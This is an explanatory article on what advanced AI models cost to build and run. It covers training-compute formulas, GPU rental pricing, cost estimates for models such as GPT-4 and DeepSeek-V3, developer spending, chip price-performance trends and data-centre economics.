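# The cost of developing advanced AI: hardware prices, copying software and algorithmic progress

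## What are the costs of building an AI system?

An AI system costs money both to create and to run. The developer pays for the computer chips, electricity, skilled staff and large amounts of data needed to create it. Whoever runs the system then pays for the chips it uses whenever it does any work, so running costs rise with the number of users, while the cost of creating the system does not.

A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a model, which consists of a small program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each of the model's simple processing units affects the next. During training, software feeds the model one example after another, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. In the main stage of its training, it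 learns to predict the next token. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

### One model, from experiments to use

Hugging Face builds AI models that anyone can download. It trained SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the company's account of how it did this, including its false starts.

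The first spending goes on experiments. The team began with a design that already worked and tested possible changes in short, small training runs. Its rule was to change nothing until a test had shown that the change helped. The team tests so much because intuition is a poor guide. For example, training on a large archive of scientific papers does little for small models and can even make them worse, although one would expect the papers to be excellent training material. Failed trials also use chips and staff time, and some changes that work at small scale fail at full size. Larger developers also pay at this stage to generate artificial training data and to train whole models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

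Data also costs money, mostly for labour. People and software collect text, images or audio, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For some later stages, people also have to label examples by hand.

The developer then carries out the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Most of the computing usually goes into pre-training, when the model processes most of its training data. For the largest models, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The developer pays for the chips, the power to run and cool them, and engineers to monitor them, since a fault can ruin expensive work. Hugging Face, for example, restarted a training run for its SmolLM3 model after a trillion tokens, about an eleventh of the planned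 total.

Next, in post-training, developers give the model selected examples to imitate, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, until it behaves as they want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage needs a moderate amount of computing and a lot of human labour, though artificial data is reducing the labour needed.

To release a model, the developer builds a product around it, with an interface and perhaps a filter for harmful requests. The developer then either runs the model for customers or publishes the weights for others to run. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies expensive hardware. After release, the main expenses are inference and the staff who fix problems and update the model.

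The number of people needed depends on how ambitious the project is. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough chips could now pre-train a large model like Meta's Llama 3, and that each further speciality needs a few more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the pay of researchers, engineers and managers over the whole project, including any company shares, and weights each person by the share of their working time spent on it.

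The same study distinguishes the purchase price of chips from the value they lose during a training run. A developer who buys chips still owns them when training ends, so the run uses up only part of their value. If a cluster of chips costs $100 million and loses 30% of its value in a year, a two-month run uses up about $5 million. This amortised cost is the right figure for calculating whether the model is worth making, but the developer or a lender must still provide the full $100 million before training starts. Renting avoids this large payment, but the rent includes the owner's profit.

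Hardware costs include the AI chips, the other components of the servers that hold them, and the fast connections between servers. Cottier and colleagues count all of these plus electricity, but they leave out the cost of buying data and constructing the data-centre building, so their totals are somewhat low.

### Measuring the computing

Estimates of the dollar cost of training usually start from a count of arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that this format resembles scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. "Compute" means either the total number of these operations or the hardware capacity available to perform them.

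FLOP counts operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, the rate at which a machine performs them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow. A chip running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) performs 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour.

For a language model, one can estimate the FLOP in a training run from two numbers. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) follows the usual convention and counts that pair as two operations. Inference therefore takes about 2 FLOP per weight for every token. Training also has to work out how each weight contributed to the error, which adds about 4 more. So:

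**training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens**

For SmolLM3 this gives 6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion, or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. In a comparison of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is close enough for most purposes, but a FLOP figure with three significant digits is probably too precise.

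Utilisation is well below 100% even when engineers are careful. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for training language models at 20% to 60%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) sets out the standard measure, which is the number of tokens processed per second times the FLOP each token needs, divided by the chip's top speed. Interruptions lower utilisation further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which utilisation was 21% during steady training but averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At the lower figure, the same training takes about a sixth more chip time.

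That chip time is what developers rent. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which chip makers first designed for computer graphics, and the usual unit of rental is the GPU-hour: one chip for one hour. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars in two steps:

**GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)**

**cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour**

If chips have a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, run at 25% utilisation and cost $2 per GPU-hour, SmolLM3's 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would take about 220,000 GPU-hours and cost about $440,000. The trillion tokens before the restart would have cost about $40,000 on the same assumptions. These figures exclude experiments, salaries and data.

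The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In their estimates for several companies, Denain and Wu vary the price from $1.50 to $3.00 and utilisation in pre-training from 15% to 35%. The same amount of arithmetic costs more than four times as much under the most expensive combination as under the cheapest. The number format also matters, because storing each number in half as many bits makes it less precise but typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second.

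### Fixed and marginal cost

Economists call spending that does not depend on the number of users a fixed cost. Experiments, data and the final training run belong here: they cost the same whether ten people use the model or ten million. Marginal cost is what one more unit of use adds, which for an AI model is mainly chip time and electricity. The average cost per user is then:

**average cost = fixed cost ÷ number of users + marginal cost**

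Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop, and serving one person for a year costs $20.

| Users | Development cost per user | Running cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| 1 million | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| 10 million | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 100 million | $1 | $20 | $21 |

With few users, nearly all of the average cost per user is development, and a developer who charges $50 a year loses a lot of money. With 100 million users, development is a tiny share of the average cost, but the average can never fall below the $20 marginal cost of serving each user. Running the model for that many users costs $2 billion a year, twenty times what it cost to develop.

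A developer whose model goes out of date in a year has to pay the fixed cost again, so it has little time to spread that cost over many users. Marginal cost depends on how far ahead one looks. If a company already owns idle chips, serving one more user costs it little more than electricity, but if the chips are busy, it needs more chips to serve more users.

### What sets the cost of a capability

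Computing is the part of the fixed cost that hardware and methods change most directly. For any given capability, such as reaching a certain score on a test, it obeys a simple identity:

**compute cost of a capability = FLOP required ÷ FLOP obtained per dollar**

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, derive the same relation starting from the money instead. An investment *i* buys an amount of computing *b* that depends on the hardware: *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*). That computing produces a model whose performance *p* depends on the methods: *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*). Together these give *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)). To find the cost of a given performance, one works backwards, first to the FLOP it requires and then to the dollars those FLOP cost. If every dollar buys the same amount of computing, the last step is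 to divide the FLOP required by the FLOP per dollar.

A new training technique or better data may let a model reach the same score with less arithmetic. Better hardware, lower rental prices and higher utilisation increase the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys. On the assumptions used for SmolLM3, that amount is about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

As an illustration, if a capability requires 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a dollar buys 10<sup>17</sup>, the computing costs $10 million. If researchers find a method that needs half as many operations, the cost falls to $5 million. If a dollar also buys twice as many operations, the cost falls to $2.5 million. Because the two gains multiply, modest progress on both soon produces a large change in cost. A developer could instead keep spending $10 million and train a more capable model.

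The identity covers only computing, so salaries and data are additional costs. Its result also depends on which operations one counts. If experiments took three times as much computing as the final run, developing the capability required four times the FLOP of that run. A second developer who already knew which experiments had worked might need little more than the FLOP of the final run.

The identity also applies only if someone knows a method that works. Pilz and colleagues note that access to large amounts of computing does not guarantee a powerful model. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, still requires an idea that nobody has had. If it does, the FLOP required is unknown, so the cost cannot be calculated from hardware prices.

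## How much does it cost to develop a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In 2023, the hardware and electricity for such a model's final training run cost about $40 million. A much larger run, whose cost this section calculates step by step, would cost about $800 million at recent rental prices. The research that precedes a final run usually costs more than the run. A whole company spends even more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paid nearly $10 billion for computing in the third quarter of 2026. People quote all of these amounts as the cost of developing AI, although each includes different things.

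### Models released up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 kinds of AI chip.

Their preferred method builds up the cost of the final training run from the price of the hardware. They start with the price of one chip, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. They then assume that hardware loses value steadily as better chips appear, so that after one year it is worth 72% of its original price. The hardware cost of a training run is the value that the chips lose while they are working on it:

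**hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

A year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when the run begins. The chip loses slightly less than 32% over a full year (28%) because the rate applies to a value that keeps shrinking.

The estimate also includes the cost of electricity. For each chip-hour, this is the chip's rated power times the share of that power it typically draws, plus an allowance for cooling and power distribution, all multiplied by the price of electricity.

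Suppose a chip costs $10,000, and its share of the server and network brings the developer's cost to about $20,200. If training starts a year later, that equipment is worth about $14,600 and loses about 54 cents of value per hour of training. Suppose also that the chip draws three-quarters of its rated 700 watts, cooling adds a fifth to that, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power then costs about 5 cents an hour, which brings the total to about 59 cents per chip-hour.

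By this method, the final run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and that of Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The Google figure is less certain because Google designed its own chips and did not sell them, so they had no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated the chips' value first from the cost of making them and then from the price of comparable GPUs. The second estimate was roughly four to five times the first, and they used a middle value of about $5,000 per chip.

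On average across the models, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost of the final training run, other server parts for 29%, the network for 17% and electricity for 9%.

A second method multiplies the number of chip-hours by what a cloud company charged at the time to rent that kind of chip, instead of using hardware prices. This is simpler, but the estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think the rental method overstates what large developers pay, since most of them own their chips or negotiate private rates.

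Neither method includes the cost of experiments or staff. The team tried to include both in a third estimate, which covered OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to reproduce GPT-3. To account for experiments, failed runs, testing and fine-tuning, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4. For staff, they used the list of contributors on each model's research paper and, for most of the models, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the project. A full-time employee cost about $330,000 a year, including company shares.

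On this fuller count, staff took 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Without the company shares, the staff portion falls to between about a fifth and a third. These are the results for GPT-4:

| What the figure covers | Estimated cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware value lost over the whole development | $90 million |
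| Buying all the training hardware | $800 million |

If hardware made up 47% to 64% of GPT-4's full development cost, the total, including staff and energy, was about $140 million to $190 million.

The staff figures are the weakest part of this estimate. The GPT-3 paper listed 25 contributors, the GPT-4 report 284 and the Gemini report 941, and outsiders can only guess how much each person did. For 428 of the Gemini contributors, Cottier and colleagues assumed about 1% of a full-time job, and they suspect even this was too much. Staff made up 49% of Gemini Ultra's estimated cost, the highest proportion of any model in the analysis, partly for this reason and partly because Google's own chips made its hardware unusually cheap. Shares in a young company are also hard to value. The hardware estimate leaves out interest on any money the developer borrowed to buy the chips.

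### Pricing a larger run

Outsiders seldom know what a developer paid for its chips, so for newer models the rental method is often the only practical one. Combining the two steps from the previous section gives a single formula:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 2,500 times the compute of SmolLM3, would cost about $800 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu, working for the research group Epoch AI, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is the speed of Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, one chip completes about 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 400 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish it in about five and a half months.

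The 35% utilisation is the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. They chose a fairly low range because the H800 does arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's better-known H100 but moves data more slowly, so it is idle more of the time, waiting for data. The next table gives the cost of the same run at other utilisation levels and prices within their ranges.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
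|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 400 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | 560 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | 940 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

Cost is proportional to the rental price divided by utilisation, so a developer whose engineers raise utilisation from 15% to 35% saves more than one who gets the rental price cut in half.

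Denain and Wu give the chip a higher peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 1.513 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. With the same 35% utilisation and $2 price, the run would cost about $525 million. In practice, some of this gain may disappear, because a chip that calculates faster can spend more of its time waiting for data.

A single utilisation figure works badly for models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning. In this form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task and software rewards the successful ones. The chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses less of their arithmetic capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put utilisation at this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text, but at 1% to 10% in their appendix.

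Two models with the same FLOP count can differ in cost by a factor of two, depending on how their developers trained them. If a fifth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest runs at 35%, the reinforcement learning costs about $560 million and everything else about $640 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. If utilisation in reinforcement learning is only 5%, the total is nearly $1.8 billion.

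### Checking the formula against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published enough detail to test the formula. According to the technical report released with its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024, pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle, and then post-training it, brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million.

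DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. With the 16-bit peak speed and 35% utilisation, the formula gives 2.64 million GPU-hours for pre-training, within about 1% of the published number.

The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is higher. Measured against the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use, utilisation was about 23%. Someone who knew about the 8-bit arithmetic but not the GPU-hours would have applied the full utilisation range of 15% to 35% and predicted between 1.7 million and 4.0 million GPU-hours. The true number falls inside that range, but without figures from the developer, an estimate of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of one and a half.

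The $5.6 million covers only the rental value of the chips during the final training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The figure also omits salaries, the cost of obtaining data and the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, eleven times the quoted figure.

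DeepSeek's $5.6 million is therefore fairly compared with the cost of GPT-4's final training run, not with the $140 million or more that OpenAI spent on developing GPT-4. The final run cost $40 million based on hardware prices, and perhaps twice that at rental prices. At rental prices, DeepSeek-V3 was still much cheaper, but by a factor of about 14 rather than 25 or more.

### The final run as a share of research computing

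A company's total spending on research computing gives a rough idea of what the missing experiments cost, if one can work out how much of that spending went to final runs. Denain and Wu did this for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies had to publish their accounts before selling shares to the public in January 2026. For OpenAI, the study relies on an earlier Epoch AI estimate of its spending in 2024.

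| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It covers all the models each company released in the matching period, so OpenAI's $480 million includes GPT-4.5 and other models. According to Cottier and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. If the estimate for OpenAI is right, all of its final runs together cost about half that.

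The research spending of the two Chinese companies comes from their accounts, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs. They took the training FLOP of each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars with the rental formula. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for training some months before it releases the model. They included both pre-training and post-training, and where a company released a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the shared training only once.

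To see how uncertain the shares were, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP counts. In each repetition they used the same price and utilisation assumptions for all the models. This is cautious because a price that is too high for one model is probably too high for all of them, so the errors do not cancel out in the total.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator. MiniMax did not publish enough to determine its training compute precisely. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% chance that the cost was between $5 million and $51 million. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%.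 This is an underestimate, because the research spending in the calculation still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

The share of Z.ai's research spending that went to final runs may be overstated. Its accounts separate out the fees it paid to outside computing suppliers, but not the cost of the research hardware it owns. Including that hardware would raise research spending and lower the share.

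Despite these problems, final runs took well under half of research computing at all three companies. The differences between the companies are much less certain. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others' work, and so use a larger share of its computing for final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally.

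Besides artificial data and unreleased models, the research budget pays for basic research that may not improve a product for years, and for trial models of different sizes. Even if each trial uses only 1% of the final run's compute, 200 trials cost twice as much as the final run.

Developers pay for some chip time in which little arithmetic happens, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs crash, and engineers stop runs to look for faults. Engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during a final training run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. A final run that takes 10% of the money might account for 20% of the FLOP if utilisation in the rest of the research is a bit less than half as high.

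These results suggest that the estimates up to 2023 may allow too little for experiments when applied to recent models. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. At the three companies, research computing cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Some of the gap arises because the first ratio is measured in FLOP and the second in dollars. Some arises because a company's research budget includes work on future models and on ideas that never reach a product, while the earlier study counted only the work behind one model. Experiments may also have become a larger part of development since GPT-4, but the two studies overlap too little to show it.

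Dividing the cost of a model's final run by 9.6% does not give the model's full cost, because much of the research this would count would also help with the next model. For an $800 million run, the result would be about $8.3 billion. A company with OpenAI's 2024 spending pattern would spend that much on research computing in a year if the run were its only release.

### What whole companies spend

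Company accounts avoid the problem of deciding which experiments belong to which model. They also include the cost of serving customers, which is not part of development, so it helps to separate the two. Epoch AI has done this for three developers, counting non-cash costs such as pay in company shares:

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
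|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other costs | Included with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

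Research computing was the largest expense at all three companies. At Z.ai it cost twenty times as much as the computing that served customers, which is to be expected for a company that had few paying users and was still building its models.

The figures for the Chinese companies come from their published accounts. Those for Anthropic are less reliable, because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. For example, it calculated the $2.7 billion for serving customers from reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and kept 40% of it after paying the direct costs of the service.

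Epoch AI lists $142 million of research computing for MiniMax over nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months that include the same nine. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research computing in the last quarter of 2024. If the twelve-month figure is too low, final runs were less than 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing.

Better figures for Anthropic became available in October 2026, when it filed to go public. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This includes both training new models and serving customers (Lorica, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

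Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing in six months. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Research and development therefore took at least about $4.5 billion, more than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research computing in the whole of 2025.

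Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion in a year, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If Anthropic divided its spending between research and serving customers as it did in the first half of the year, it spent less than $3.3 billion on serving customers that quarter.

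Anthropic paid very different prices for different parts of its computing, so the size of the bill does not directly show how much computing it bought. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports from the filing that about $5.0 billion went on short-term contracts. Anthropic told investors that these cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts for comparable computing. If the short-term price were 50% higher, for instance, the same computing would have cost about $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and the whole bill would have been about $8.2 billion. In the rental formula, this changes the price per GPU-hour but not the number of GPU-hours.

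Staff cost far less than computing. Dina puts Anthropic's personnel costs for the quarter at $1.711 billion, of which $1.1 billion was paid in shares. The remaining $0.6 billion or so covered other pay and benefits, compared with $9.9 billion for computing.

Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Computing made up about 57% of this and personnel about 10%. The company also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. Those charges are unrelated to building a model, which is one reason to be careful about using a company's total expenses to measure development cost.

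Staff also seem to account for a smaller share of development costs than they did for the four older models that Cottier and colleagues studied, where they made up 29% to 49% of the full cost. If at least half of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter was for research, then personnel made up at most about a quarter of the combined cost of research computing and personnel. The share for development staff alone would be lower, because the personnel figure includes people in sales and other jobs who do not develop models.

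OpenAI spends even more in total. Its costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. The writer Ed Zitron reported these numbers from an audited statement that OpenAI had not published, and the *Financial Times* verified them. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing alone, for both research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

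Google and Meta are harder to assess because their AI laboratories share chips with the companies' other businesses, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips instead of the spending. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, probably had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips. Even 1 million H100s running all year would provide about 8.8 billion GPU-hours, which would cost about $17.5 billion to rent at $2 an hour. The $800 million training run would use 400 million GPU-hours, less than 5% of that capacity.

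## Is AI hardware getting cheaper?

A new AI chip usually costs more than the one it replaces, but it does so much more arithmetic that each unit of computing costs less. From 2023 to 2025, the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year. The hourly price of renting a chip also fell from 2023 until late 2025, but it rose steeply in 2026, even for chips that had been on sale for years.

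The price of a chip, its price per unit of performance and its hourly rental price can move in different directions. A chip's price depends on what it costs to make and how much profit the seller can add. The price per unit of performance also depends on how fast the chip is. The rental price depends mostly on how many chips are currently available and how many people want them.

Epoch AI compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 from 2016 and the GB300 from 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years, the same as the recent trend.

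### What a dollar of chips buys

To measure the recent trend, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips of each kind companies sold in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and what buyers paid. The data cover 24 kinds of chip. For each quarter, the calculation is:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × number sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × number sold)**

The symbol Σ means a sum over all types of chip, so a chip that sells in large numbers affects the result more than a better chip that few people buy.

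"Performance" here means the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores the same as one that does 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> on 8-bit numbers. This stops a chip from looking twice as good just because its maker quotes its speed for 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

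By this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Fitting a steady growth rate to all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the cost of a fixed amount of performance falls by about a third each year. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

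The growth was far from steady. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's sales data, shows average performance per dollar and the share of spending that went to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. A performance per dollar of 1 equals that of an H100, from the older Hopper generation, at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips | Share spent on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar |
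|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.9 |
| Spring 2024 | $27 billion | 0% | 1.0 |
| Late 2024 | $39 billion | 20% | 1.3 |
| Spring 2025 | $43 billion | 60% | 2.0 |
| Late 2025 | $60 billion | 79% | 2.3 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. After buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Existing chips got only a little cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Most of the improvement therefore went to buyers of new models.

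The 49% is a weak guide to any single year because it is based on so few quarters and only one big change of hardware generation. The trend measured in mid-2024 would have implied that progress had nearly stopped, while the trend over the following year would have implied that prices halve annually.

The calculation also uses the speeds on the chips' specification sheets, so if utilisation falls as chips get faster, the true gain is smaller. The prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the server or the network. Epoch AI uses one typical price for each chip, although large customers often negotiate their own.

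### Where the gains come from and what limits them

Most of the improvement comes from chip design. Each generation does far more arithmetic than the last, but its price rises by less. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, which reduces the benefit for some jobs.

Shorter numbers provide a further gain, which Epoch AI deliberately leaves out of its measure. Blackwell chips can calculate with numbers as short as 4 bits, and at that precision each one is much more powerful than a Hopper chip, according to IFP, an American think tank. But not every job works with numbers that short.

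This may be why people disagree about how much better Blackwell is. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but IFP considers the best Hopper chips highly competitive with Blackwell per dollar. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that H100s can still be the best value for some training. Many large models run best on GB300 systems, which link 72 chips closely together.

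Sellers' profits keep chip prices well above the cost of making them. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because of how Epoch AI counts the price. Google designs the TPU for its own use, so its price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's relatively high profit. An outside customer would probably have to pay more for a TPU than Google does.

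Hardware could therefore also become cheaper without technical progress, if competition forced Nvidia to accept a smaller profit. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs directly to other companies, but those sales came too late to be included in Epoch AI's data.

In early 2026, rising memory prices pushed hardware costs up. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Memory makers normally receive about 3% to 4% of the cost of building a data centre, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt, according to figures from the investment firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. If all of that memory became four times as expensive, the data centre would cost roughly a tenth more.

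The effect on buyers was larger than this, because server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some companies delayed or cancelled plans to install new chips. Epoch AI's price-performance data stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover any of this episode.

### The yearly cost of a large data centre

Epoch AI has modelled the cost of a typical American data centre owned by a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The data centre is filled with GB200 servers and has 1 gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that it costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and about $8.5 billion a year to own and run.

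To get from the first number to the second, Epoch AI multiplies the up-front cost by a capital recovery factor. This is the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to cover the purchase and a return on the money. The formula is the one banks use for a mortgage with equal payments:

**capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)**

Here *r* is the yearly cost of capital, meaning the return that lenders and shareholders expect, and *n* is the number of years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI calculates a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building. A 9% cost of capital would give these factors if servers lasted five and a half years and the building about fourteen.

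Without any return on capital, the factor for equipment that lasts five and a half years would be 0.18. The other 0.06 is the cost of tying up the money, about $1.5 billion a year on $26 billion of servers.

That $26 billion is an estimate of how much of the $38 billion goes on servers and networks. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which puts the total somewhat higher at $44 billion per gigawatt, computing equipment makes up $30 billion. Applying the same proportion to $38 billion gives about $26 billion for equipment and $12 billion for everything else. The yearly cost then looks roughly like this:

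| Item | Up-front cost | Capital recovery factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $26 billion | 0.24 | $6.2 billion |
| Building and power equipment | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | | | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water and land | | | about $0.1 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | | $8.5 billion |

The amount for maintenance and the other small items is just what remains of the $8.5 billion, so it is very approximate.

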